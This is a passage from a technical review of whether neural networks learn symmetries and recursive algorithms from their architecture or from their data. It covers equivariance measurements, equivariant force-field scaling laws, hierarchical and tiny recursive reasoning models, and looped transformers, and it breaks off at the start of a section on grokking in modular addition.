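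The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so Gruver and colleagues could trace a network's error to individual layers. In convolutional networks, much of it came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. In vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, the largest share came from the initial cutting, and the rest was spread over the other nonlinear layers. The shares were nearly the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, even in a convolutional network, which is designed to handle only shifts. This is good evidence that aliasing is the main cause of the error.

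They then measured the translation error of 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower error, whatever their architecture. At a given accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers or Mixers (a design without convolutions or attention). After training, the transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks. Two other measures, which used shifts of up to ten pixels, gave similar trends.

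A survey of existing models can't cleanly separate causes, because the more accurate models also tend to be larger and trained on more data, but some closer comparisons help. BlurPool reduced the translation error of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but increasing the size of a model or its data set reduced the error more. Changing only the training recipe of a very similar network, ResNeXt-50, reduced the error about as much as BlurPool did. The new recipe relied on mixing pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

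Learned symmetry is weaker on unfamiliar inputs. Every type of network was less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike anything in its training data. Equivariance fell about as much in convolutional networks as in transformers, so the part of their symmetry that aliasing had damaged was no more robust than the symmetry transformers had learned.

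These measurements depend on knowing how the output should change. That is easy for class scores, but hidden activations can transform in ways nobody specified. For example, an edge filter might subtract the pixels on the left from those on the right. Rotating the image by 180 degrees then rotates the filter's output and flips its sign. The filter is perfectly equivariant under this rotation, but a test that accounts only for the rotation of the output, and not the sign change, will give a large error.

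Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the assumption. They compute how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs in a batch, do the same for transformed copies of the inputs, and compare the two sets of similarities. If a layer is equivariant and its activations transform by some rotation or reflection, the two sets must match exactly, so a mismatch rules out this kind of equivariance, but a match doesn't prove it. The table gives their results for networks that process clouds of points in the plane. A zero in either column means perfect symmetry.

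| Network | Local equivariance error | Mismatch in similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Plain, trained on rotated copies | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Plain, trained without rotated copies | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Plain, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The local equivariance error ranks the provably equivariant network last because it assumes the wrong rule for that network's features. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's output hardly changes with its input. Neither problem undermines the survey of 410 classifiers. The survey measured the error on class scores, for which the right rule is known, and its models were accurate, so their outputs must depend on their inputs. But the table shows that a low error doesn't necessarily mean a network has learned a symmetry.

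*REViT-v2* (2026), which describes a design for rotation-equivariant vision transformers, reports the equivariance error of a randomly initialised model on ImageNet photographs. Because this model has not been trained, any symmetry it has comes from the design, so the measurement separates designed symmetry from learned symmetry.

### A symmetric function can have asymmetric layers

The survey's main result concerns the whole function from image to class scores and implies little about the layers in between. Suppose a first layer turns two pixels (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 2x₂), and a second layer adds its first input to half its second. Neither layer respects a swap of its two inputs, but together they compute x₁ + x₂, which stays the same when the pixels are swapped.

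Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues prove this general point in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) and show that something like it happens in practice. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten rotation-equivariant ones on rotated handwritten digits, using *data augmentation* to apply random rotations to the training images. Both kinds reached over 98% accuracy. During training, the ordinary networks' final representations and class probabilities became more invariant under turns of 45 degrees, but their earlier layers did not become more equivariant. The researchers conclude that the final layers produce most of the learned invariance.

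They assumed that rotating the image should rotate each channel of a hidden layer separately, so their test would miss a layer in which a rotation moves activity from one channel to another. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) allow for this by comparing each channel's rotated version with whichever other channel matches it best. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of a digit task: upright digits, rotated digits in which the class ignored the rotation, and rotated digits in which the class included it. All three networks had about the same rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers and differed only towards the end.

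Training with random crops, which shift the image, made middle and late layers more translation-equivariant. Wider networks were less equivariant internally than narrow ones, although they ended up about as invariant. Bruintjes and colleagues had expected narrow networks to be more equivariant, reasoning that a smaller network has a greater need to reuse its features efficiently.

In *SEIS*, a later layer-by-layer study, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) find a larger role for augmentation. They score a layer's equivariance by how well some linear map on image positions relates its activations before and after the image is transformed. They score its invariance by the extent to which the same spatial patterns also stay in place. They trained ResNet-18 on small photographs with and without random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the deeper layers, the equivariance score was about 0.62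 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. In the deepest layer, the invariance score was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it.

Lin and colleagues may disagree with Kvinge and colleagues partly because they define equivariance differently. Lin and colleagues accept any linear rearrangement of the positions, while Kvinge and colleagues require the pattern in each channel to rotate exactly as the image does. They also tested different transformations, and Lin and colleagues rotated images by at most 15 degrees. Schlesinger and colleagues found that even the more permissive score used by Lin and colleagues fails to recognise equivariance when a rotation mixes channels as well as positions. A finding that a hidden layer "is not equivariant" therefore rules out only the transformation rules that the test allows.

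The distinction between layers and whole functions also resolves an apparent conflict about transformers. Bruintjes and colleagues found that four convolutional networks were more translation-equivariant in their early and middle layers than a vision transformer and a Mixer, while Gruver and colleagues found no such advantage in the class scores. Lin and colleagues' scores show how both can be true. In the convolutional ResNet-101, equivariance falls from 0.94 in the first layers to 0.51 at the end, while in a vision transformer it starts at 0.44, rises to 0.59 and ends at 0.47. The convolutional design has a large effect on equivariance in the early layers but little effect by the end of the network.

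The training task also affects how much symmetry a network learns. Lin and colleagues trained networks with the same ResNet-50 encoder design to classify photographs, to outline the objects in them, or to do both at once. The network that did both had the highest equivariance and invariance scores in its last encoder layer, 0.54 and 0.22, and the one that only classified had the lowest.

### Rotated features that nobody designed

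Convolution copies each feature to every position in the image but not to other orientations. Training can produce rotated copies on its own. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They found ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Rotating the image by the right angle moves the activity from one of these neurons to the next, so the ten activations together are approximately equivariant to rotation, which acts on them as a cyclic permutation.

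The network had many such families. Some contained detectors for lines, or for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, at several orientations. Others contained the same feature in different colours or at different sizes. In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs were common, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right.

The weights have the same structure. A detector for a boundary between textures receives positive weights from fine-texture neurons on one side and from coarse-texture neurons on the other. In rotated versions of the detector, this pattern is rotated too. The weight from neuron a to neuron b is about equal to the weight from T(a) to T(b), where T replaces each neuron with its rotated counterpart. An engineer building a rotation-equivariant network would impose this equality by tying the weights. Here training produced it approximately, in an architecture that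 didn't require it.

The evidence has gaps. Olah and colleagues picked the families by hand and chose some of their examples for clarity. Some families lack a member, and some members have slightly different wiring. Theorems about fully augmented training predict equivariance for the average of a large ensemble of networks, but they don't predict families like these in a single network. Still, Olah and colleagues report at least some equivariance of this kind in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images, which makes it hard to dismiss as an accident of InceptionV1.

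They also tried the reverse, building a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons came in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half were rotation-invariant. It learned curve detectors again, along with detectors for fur and for the boundaries of objects. This supports their account of the original network, because they had predicted which features would appear, but they based that prediction on studying a trained network. The group of 16 rotations guarantees 16 copies of whatever a neuron detects. Before training, these were copies of a random filter, and training on photographs turned them into detectors for curves and fur. The new network also had "abysmal" test accuracy, which the researchers attribute to a lack of tuning, so its built-in symmetry did not make it a good classifier.

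### Does building symmetry in still pay at scale?

If large networks can learn symmetries, engineers could avoid building them in. On images, the case for leaving them out is fairly good. Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained at large scale and trained it further on digits rotated by arbitrary angles. Its test error was 1.14%, while six networks with built-in rotation handling had errors between 0.68% and 2.28%. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) compares transformers with different amounts of built-in symmetry. With a tenth of the training data, the ordinary transformer did significantly worse than the equivariant ones, but with all of the data, the differences practically disappeared. Even with little data, more symmetry was not always better, since a version with six symmetries slightly outperformed one with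 twelve.

Physical problems are a harder test, because their symmetries are exact. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that has the same overall design but is equivariant under rotations, shifts and reflections of space.

One set of experiments fixed the computing budget and varied the amount of distinct training data. The equivariant transformer did better when data were scarce. But when the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes through a small data set, with new random transformations in every pass, it became just as data-efficient.

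In the other set, data were practically unlimited and the computing budget C varied from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every budget. The error fell as C^−0.268 for the ordinary transformer and C^−0.236 for the equivariant one. The uncertainties in these exponents overlap, so the experiments provide no evidence that the gap grows or closes with scale.

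With an exponent of 0.268, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation, so a factor of two in error is a large advantage. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations under idealised assumptions. They note that two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. Equivariant networks tended to use the hardware less efficiently because they perform many small operations.

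Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a bigger effect. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise compute with slow quantum-mechanical calculations. If the molecule rotates, its energy should stay the same and the forces should rotate with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of message-passing network on up to 34 million molecular samples. One kind had no rotational constraint. The other three had one, and each represented geometry in a different way. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

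| Network | What it computes with | Compute exponent | Error removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 60% |

When exponents differ, the gap between architectures widens with scale, which contradicts the common view that a better architecture only lowers the error by a constant factor. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of training time, so it doesn't depend on idealised counts. The exponents for the amount of data and the number of weights gave the same ranking.

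They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through a *symmetry loss*, an extra term that penalises errors on rotated copies of each molecule. With five copies per molecule, training took six times the computation, but the compute exponent stayed the same. When they trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the unconstrained network's usual exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

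The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Brehmer and colleagues changed the symmetry while keeping most of the transformer's design, so their comparison isolates the effect of symmetry better. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four networks that also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms a single message can involve. They worked at what they call academic scale, with models that fit on one graphics processor, and tested only one simple symmetry loss.

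Another way of training for symmetry has done better. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, train an ordinary transformer so that its internal representations, as well as its outputs, become rotation-equivariant. On a large molecular collection it performed about as well as leading equivariant models and 40% to 60% better than the same approach with augmentation. This makes Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result on symmetry losses hard to generalise, but it doesn't refute their work, since a method can reduce the error at every size tested without changing the exponent.

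Some of the best-known systems don't build in rotational equivariance. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, uses a non-equivariant network trained with data augmentation. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit. AlphaFold 3's success shows that good results don't require built-in symmetry, but it doesn't show how a well-designed equivariant version would have compared.

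### Which symmetries are cheap to learn

Force-field designers rarely give up every symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) offers a way to decide which ones to build in, by counting the transformed copies of each structure that a network would need in training. It notes that mirror-type inversion needs one extra copy, while learning that the order of the atoms doesn't matter is infeasible. Twenty identical atoms can be listed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Rotations fall in between, and averaging a network's predictions over a grid of rotations can reduce its remaining errors. Accordingly, almost all current models based on graph networks build in permutations and shifts, while several leave rotations to training.

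Achieving exact symmetry through augmentation takes many transformed copies of the data, even for rotations. For models built from polynomials, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) states that the number of rotated copies needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the polynomial's degree. With randomly chosen rotations, the remaining error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies.

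*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores many leading models on rotational equivariance. Families with built-in equivariance, such as MACE and NequIP, score above 0.98, and mostly 1.000. The PET, ORB and AllScaip models, whose architectures don't enforce equivariance, score close to zero. These low scores reflect a strict test of symmetry, which doesn't directly measure how accurate the models' forces are. But a long simulation may need more exact symmetry than a low average error guarantees.

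The audit also tested mirror symmetry, which some architectures leave to training even though they build in rotational symmetry. Among models with the same construction, some are mirror-symmetric to the limit of numerical precision and others are not, so the architecture doesn't show which models have learned the symmetry. The audit concludes that large-scale pretraining can produce this symmetry but need not, and that the size of the training set doesn't predict whether it will.

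An exact symmetry also doesn't explain much about performance by itself. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all rotation-equivariant, yet their compute exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Within eSEN, allowing more detailed tensors raised the exponent further without changing the symmetry. The designs differ in which rotation-equivariant functions they can represent and learn with little compute. Building in the symmetry reduces the compute needed to find the right force law, but the energies and forces in the training data determine which law the network learns.

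## Does a recursive design make a trained network compute recursively?

A recursive network applies the same block of weights repeatedly, whatever values training gives those weights, but each application need not carry out one step of a recursive algorithm. The block might compute the answer on its first pass and return it unchanged on later passes. A network without a recursive design might also learn to follow the nested structure of its input.

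### Trees in the design and trees in the data

Sentences have nested parts, so a recursive network, which computes a fold over a sentence's parse tree, seems better suited to language than a network that reads from left to right. In *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015) tested whether a left-to-right network could still learn to use tree structure.

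The experiment used an artificial language of logical formulas with six variables, the words *and*, *or* and *not*, and brackets. Each network was given two formulas and had to classify the logical relation between them as one of seven types. For example, p₃ entails (p₃ *or* p₂). Three tree networks used the brackets to build their trees, while an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, processed the brackets as ordinary symbols. All four were trained on short formulas and then tested on longer ones.

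When the training formulas had at most four connectives, the LSTM's accuracy dropped by 10 points on test formulas with five, while no tree network's accuracy dropped by more than 4.4. When the training formulas had up to six, the LSTM's accuracy dropped by only 3 points just past that limit, and it handled long formulas better than the best tree network trained on formulas with at most three connectives. So the LSTM learned to use a nested structure that its design lacks, but it needed more data to do so, and the tree networks stayed ahead in every experiment.

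A tree design doesn't guarantee sensible trees. Some networks choose a tree for each sentence and learn how to choose only from their success at the final task. In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) rebuilt two such networks. One classified sentences better than networks that use trees from a conventional parser. But its trees were shallower than standard parses, matched no theory of syntax that the researchers knew of, and weren't especially consistent between training runs with different random starts. The fold equations hold for any tree, so they didn't steer training toward the linguists' trees.

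### A hierarchy with little effect

Interest in recursive designs revived in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore lab Sapient. With 27 million weights and about a thousand training examples, it solved many hard Sudokus and mazes on which the language models of the time scored zero. It also did well on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

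HRM keeps two internal states. Its designers intended the low-level state z_L for fast, detailed work and the high-level state z_H for slower planning. With x for the encoded input, the network repeats

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

several times and then carries out

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

once. After a few of these cycles it reads an answer off z_H. An outer loop feeds both states back in for another round, up to 16 rounds in all, unless a learned signal stops it earlier.

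ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replaced HRM's two-module core with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training pipeline (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025). Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and it matched HRM when both used only one outer round. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

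The outer loop mattered much more. A second round raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of this gain came from training with the loop, which mainly improved what the network does in a single round. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

Later work also found that the hierarchy isn't essential. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a recurrent transformer with a single state, and it solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. But networks without repeated refinement got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared one shared module with two separate ones, keeping the number of weights the same, and neither design won consistently across five kinds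 of puzzle. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added a further level of nesting to HRM and two of its successors and found no consistent gain. However, their training budget was so small that none of the networks solved more than a few tasks, and it is still unclear whether extra nesting helps.

The modules' intended roles don't predict what they do, either. Rodrigues and Kang changed the states of trained HRMs while they ran. On Sudoku, freezing the high-level state (z_H) near the start lowered per-cell accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state (z_L) had almost no effect. The evolving solution was apparently in z_H. On mazes, they replaced one state at a time with the corresponding state from a different maze. From the fourth step on, replacing z_L reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing z_H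 had little effect until the last step. The half-finished path was apparently in z_L, although z_H still mattered for the final output. The two models have the same architecture but were trained on different puzzles.

### The same loop on different puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops the separate modules. One network with two layers and about 7 million weights alternately updates a working state and a draft answer. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took a public copy of TRM and decoded its answers after every recursion step. It solved 38.25% of the 400 tasks after the first step. After the fourth, the last step used in training, it solved 40.50%, a gain of nine tasks. Running it for six steps changed nothing. Voting contributed more than the later steps. The standard procedure takes a majority vote over 1,000 transformed copies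 of each task, and without it accuracy fell from 40.00% to 29.25%.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also replaced each task's identifier with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell to 0%. This may look like proof of memorisation, but it follows from how the model receives its tasks. As ARC Prize explains for HRM and Neri and colleagues for TRM as well, the network never sees a task's example grids next to the question. It trains on them separately, and this training shapes a vector of numbers that belongs to the task's identifier. At test time that vector is the network's only information about the rule, so any network, recursive or not, should fail with the wrong one. (Roye-Azar and colleagues state that the evaluation identifiers didn't occur in training, which contradicts both descriptions of the pipeline.)

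TRM has about 876,000 of these vectors, one for each transformed version of each task. They contain 449 million numbers, compared with 6.8 million weights in the network itself. The architecture specifies only that a vector enters with the input, so what the vector encodes about the task depends on the examples.

One step achieves nearly all of the final performance on ARC-AGI-1, but not on Sudoku. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a study in which TRM kept solving more hard Sudokus as it was run far beyond its training depth. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that extra steps at test time helped their own recursive model most on Sudoku and an arithmetic task, and little on mazes or ARC-AGI. They also retrained several designs in one code base. The table gives the percentage of problems each design solved. URM, the Universal Reasoning Model, adds convolutions to a loop like TRM's.

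| Task | No recurrence | HRM | TRM | URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 77.6 |
| Maze | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1, first attempt | 30.8 | 32.0 | 40.0 | 49.8 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 55.4 |

Recurrence made a very large difference on Sudoku and mazes and a smaller one on ARC-AGI-1. The most surprising results are in the last row, for the Game of Life, which updates a grid of cells by one fixed rule. The network has to predict the grid after k updates. HRM and TRM did slightly worse than the network without a loop, even though the task is well suited to one. URM did far better, perhaps because the rule depends only on neighbouring cells and convolutions are good at local rules. Its training recipe also differed, so the convolutions may not explain all of the improvement.

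### Refining or guessing?

HRM's training method relies on an assumption about how its loop behaves. Tracing the effect of a weight back through every round would be expensive, so the method differentiates only the last update. The justification is that once the state reaches a value z* that gives the right answer, the loop should leave it there. Then z* is a *fixed point*, with z* = F(z*, x; θ), where F is one round. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

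dz*/dθ = (I − ∂F/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ.

If ∂F/∂z is close to zero, the easily computed estimate ∂F/∂θ is nearly right. Suppose the state z is a single number and F = 0.1z + θ. The fixed point is θ/0.9, so the true derivative is about 1.11, and the estimate is 1. With F = 0.9z + θ, the fixed point is 10θ and the true derivative is 10, but the estimate is still 1.

The architecture does not ensure that the solution is a fixed point. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this with Sudokus that had only one row or even one cell to fill in. HRM was stable on only about 75% of them. On others it found the solution and then changed it, and occasionally it failed to solve a puzzle with a single empty cell. But on the very hard puzzles it had been trained for, it kept any solution it found.

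Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and so gave the network little practice with nearly finished ones. They added one easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, and didn't change the architecture. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. Given suitable data, the network could learn the fixed point that the theory had assumed.

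Ren and Liu also followed individual hard puzzles from round to round. The error typically fell quickly at first, stayed level for many rounds and then dropped to zero all at once. Sometimes the state settled at a false fixed point with a wrong answer. They conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. As further evidence, they relabelled the digits, which turns a Sudoku into an equivalent one. A majority vote over nine relabelled copies raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A network that had fully learned this symmetry would give equivalent answers to all the copies and gain nothing from the vote, so HRM hadn't fully learned it, although its training included such transformations.

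Not everyone accepts the guessing account. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining a solution while taking the puzzle's rules into account. In a blog post, the Poggio Lab observes that rule violations gradually disappear from the intermediate Sudoku grids and concludes that the model is "genuinely refining".

Some of this evidence fits both accounts. Rodrigues and Kang show that the number of wrong cells falls steadily over the rounds, but they average over many puzzles. If each puzzle's error drops suddenly but in a different round, the average still falls gradually, and Ren and Liu also found a smooth curve when they averaged. The experiments on internal states are more informative. Moving a later z_H into an earlier round slightly improved accuracy, and moving an earlier one into a later round reduced it. The state therefore carries progress forward, so the rounds aren't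 independent guesses, though progress could still come in sudden jumps after long plateaus. Neither pair of researchers found a procedure that a programmer would recognise, such as filling in forced digits one by one.

### One function, several algorithms

A *group word problem* is better suited than Sudoku to looking for such a procedure, because it has an agreed list of intermediate steps and a Sudoku puzzle does not. The network receives a sequence of group elements g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and must output every running product (g₁, g₁g₂, g₁g₂g₃ and so on).

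One way to multiply a sequence of n elements is to work along it, which takes about n steps. Another is a *parallel scan*. In the first round, each position multiplies its element by the one before it, giving a product of two. In the second, it combines its result with the one two places back, giving a product of four. Eight elements take three rounds, and n elements take about log₂ n. Both procedures produce the same outputs because (ab)c = a(bc). The full product is a fold, and only one function satisfies the fold's equations, but the theorem that establishes this doesn't determine which procedure computes that function.

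*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies which procedure looped transformers learn. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers T times.

Skipping one pass to see whether the output gets worse is an unreliable test for step-by-step computation, because the network's state may already have stopped changing. Suppose a network has 20 passes and its state stops changing after the eighth. Skipping pass 15 then has no effect, and the states after passes 15 and 16 are identical, whether the first eight passes carried out a serial procedure, a scan or something else. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers on two simple tasks until all of them were perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Skipping a pass preserved every correct answer in all 50 models that solved enough examples to test,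 so the test didn't distinguish models that did well on longer inputs from models that did poorly.

They instead measure when each answer settles. For an input of length n that the network solves, the *convergence time* τ(n, i) is the first pass from which the output at position i keeps its final value. They take the largest τ over all positions and track its growth with n. It should stay constant if the network uses a shortcut of fixed depth, grow like log n for a parallel scan, and grow in proportion to n for a serial procedure. As a check, they forced a network to work serially by revealing the items one per pass, and the largest τ grew by 1.00 pass per item. They report no similar check on a network known to run a parallel scan.

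They then trained networks with the whole sequence visible from the start. The main groups were S₄, the 24 reorderings of four objects, and A₅, a group of 60 reorderings of five objects. Every network that learned the task worked serially, solving a roughly constant number of positions per pass from left to right. This speed was close to n/T, the slowest that would finish a sequence of length n in the T passes allowed. On S₄, it was 0.51 when training allowed 2n passes, 1.00 for n passes, 2.00 for n/2 and 4.00 for n/4. A parallel scan of 32 elements needs only five rounds, but networks with 32 passes available still advanced one position per pass.

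The relation has exceptions. On parity, the speed never fell below 1 to 1.5 positions per pass, however many passes training allowed, and on A₅ it reached only about 2.5 when the budget required 4. Extra passes can also reduce accuracy. Some S₄ networks trained on tight budgets got 69% of positions right after 8 passes and 97% after 16, but only 78% after 48.

An intervention by Zhang and colleagues supports the serial reading. Replacing the state at one position partway through a run never damaged earlier positions, and it damaged later positions only if the moving front hadn't yet passed them. So the outputs settle from left to right because each depends on the ones before it.

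The role of weight tying is less certain. Zhang and colleagues argue that tying makes networks learn the serial procedure instead of the parallel scan. Their evidence that untied networks learn the parallel scan comes from earlier work by Liu and colleagues (2023) on standard transformers, and they didn't measure convergence times in their own untied networks. They compared accuracy at a fixed depth of 12 layers. With the same number of weights, tied networks got 21% of positions right on S₄ sequences of length 64, against 15% for untied ones. On A₅ the figures were 10% and 5%, and the untied networks were at chance. At equal width, untied networks have about ten times as many weights, and they did better on both groups. All of these scores are low. They suggest that tying helps a network with a given number of weights, but they provide little evidence about which algorithm the untied networks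 used.

### Following a path hop by hop

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison of tied and untied networks. In its task, 16 numbered nodes form a closed ring. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, and the network must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. One network ran a block of four layers eight times. The other had 32 separate layers, so it did the same amount of computation with eight times as many weights. The table shows how many of five training runs, each with a different random seed, solved the task at different learning rates, which set how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step.

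| Learning rate | Looped | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both architectures can express a solution, but training found one over a wider range of learning rates when the weights were tied. Tying the weights may not explain the whole difference, because the looped network also had a different initialisation and received a learned signal marking each pass.

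Sesodia and colleagues then trained linear classifiers, or *probes*, to read the intermediate nodes from the network's state just before the answer. In the looped network, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart. In the untied network that had succeeded at the lower learning rate, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers on a four-hop question. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30.

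The probes read the state at only one position in the prompt, so the untied network may have been working at other positions during those 25 layers. It could, for example, have joined pairs of links into two-hop links, as a parallel scan would, and copied the result to the probed position at the end.

A readable node isn't necessarily one that the network uses. Rodrigues and Kang could read broken Sudoku rules from HRM's states with about 88% accuracy, but erasing the directions their probes relied on did no more harm than erasing random ones. Sesodia and colleagues therefore copied the looped network's state from a run with the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three seeds, the network always completed the other run's path if they made the swap after the second pass or later. In the third seed, it did so only from the sixth pass on. In a stricter test, they copied a state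 from a run with a different ring. The network should then have followed the new links from the copied node, but it did in only one of five seeds.

The staircase depended on the number of passes. With 16 passes for eight hops, two of three seeds took about one hop per pass and then made no further hops. The third gave correct answers although most of the intermediate nodes never became readable. With four passes, the network took several hops in each. A staircase does not require tied weights either. When Sesodia and colleagues added a loss on the outputs of some of the untied network's middle layers, it solved the task in two of five seeds at the higher learning rate and also built a staircase, though with less regular steps.

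All of these networks are small, and every hop in the task has a correct answer. Sesodia and colleagues note that earlier researchers found only limited evidence of such a chain in Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model. They suspect this is because its training varied the number of passes and used text that has no correct node at each step. How those researchers read the model's states may also explain part of the difference.

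### What settles the algorithm

Chance had a large effect. On A₅, 8 of 22 random seeds produced a network that could chain products, and the others never got past the second position. Zhang and colleagues also trained four networks on 32-bit sequences from a public benchmark of running sums, and all four were perfect at that length. At 64 bits, two were still perfect and two got no sequence entirely right, although all four had the same architecture, data and training accuracy.

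The order of training tasks also mattered. The group S₅ contains all 120 reorderings of five objects. Its word problem has the same circuit complexity as that of A₅, and circuit complexity limits what a transformer can do in one pass. But no network learned S₅ from the usual curriculum of gradually longer sequences. When Zhang and colleagues first taught the networks to multiply pairs, all ten seeds succeeded. They also took networks that had learned A₅ at one position per pass and trained them with fewer passes. In all four seeds, the networks kept the serial procedure and doubled its speed.

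Shakhvalieva and colleagues made an even smaller change. They varied only which of the repeated updates the training method differentiated, and kept the data, seed, optimiser and forward computation the same. Their network is given the digits of a calculation and its result, and has to restore the missing operators. For example, given "3 4 ? 5 ?" and the result 35, it should produce "3 4 + 5 ×", which means (3 + 4) × 5. One choice of updates gave 99.60% accuracy on results in the training range and 17.88% on larger ones. Another choice, with the same number of updates in different places, gave 96.34% and 71.16%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 53-point gap is unlikely to be noise, because other versions of their model varied by only a few points between seeds.

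A recursive design therefore permits several algorithms, including some that fail on inputs just beyond the training data. Tying the weights makes it easier for training to find step-by-step algorithms, at least in small networks on tasks with clear steps. The algorithm a network learns depends on its data, the number of passes it is allowed, the details of its training and its random seed.

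## Do learned features follow the task, the data or the architecture?

To separate the effects of the task, the data and the architecture, researchers have to change one while keeping the other two fixed. This is easiest with small mathematical tasks, where they can read the learned solution out of the weights and compare it with known mathematics.

### Fourier features without built-in symmetry

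Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols and looks up an *embedding*, a trainable list of 128 numbers, for each. It then gives every possible answer c a score, called a *logit*, and predicts the answer with the highest score. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it memorised quickly. It got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as *grokking*.

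This architecture has no cyclic symmetry. Renaming the 113 numbers at random would change neither the architecture nor the distribution of its starting weights, so only the sums in the training data carry information about which number follows which. Yet the trained network placed the numbers on circles. The embedding of a consisted mostly of the values cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. The later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The logit of c was roughly a weighted sum, over these frequencies, of

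cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens only when c equals a + b modulo p. The table shows this for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2.

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
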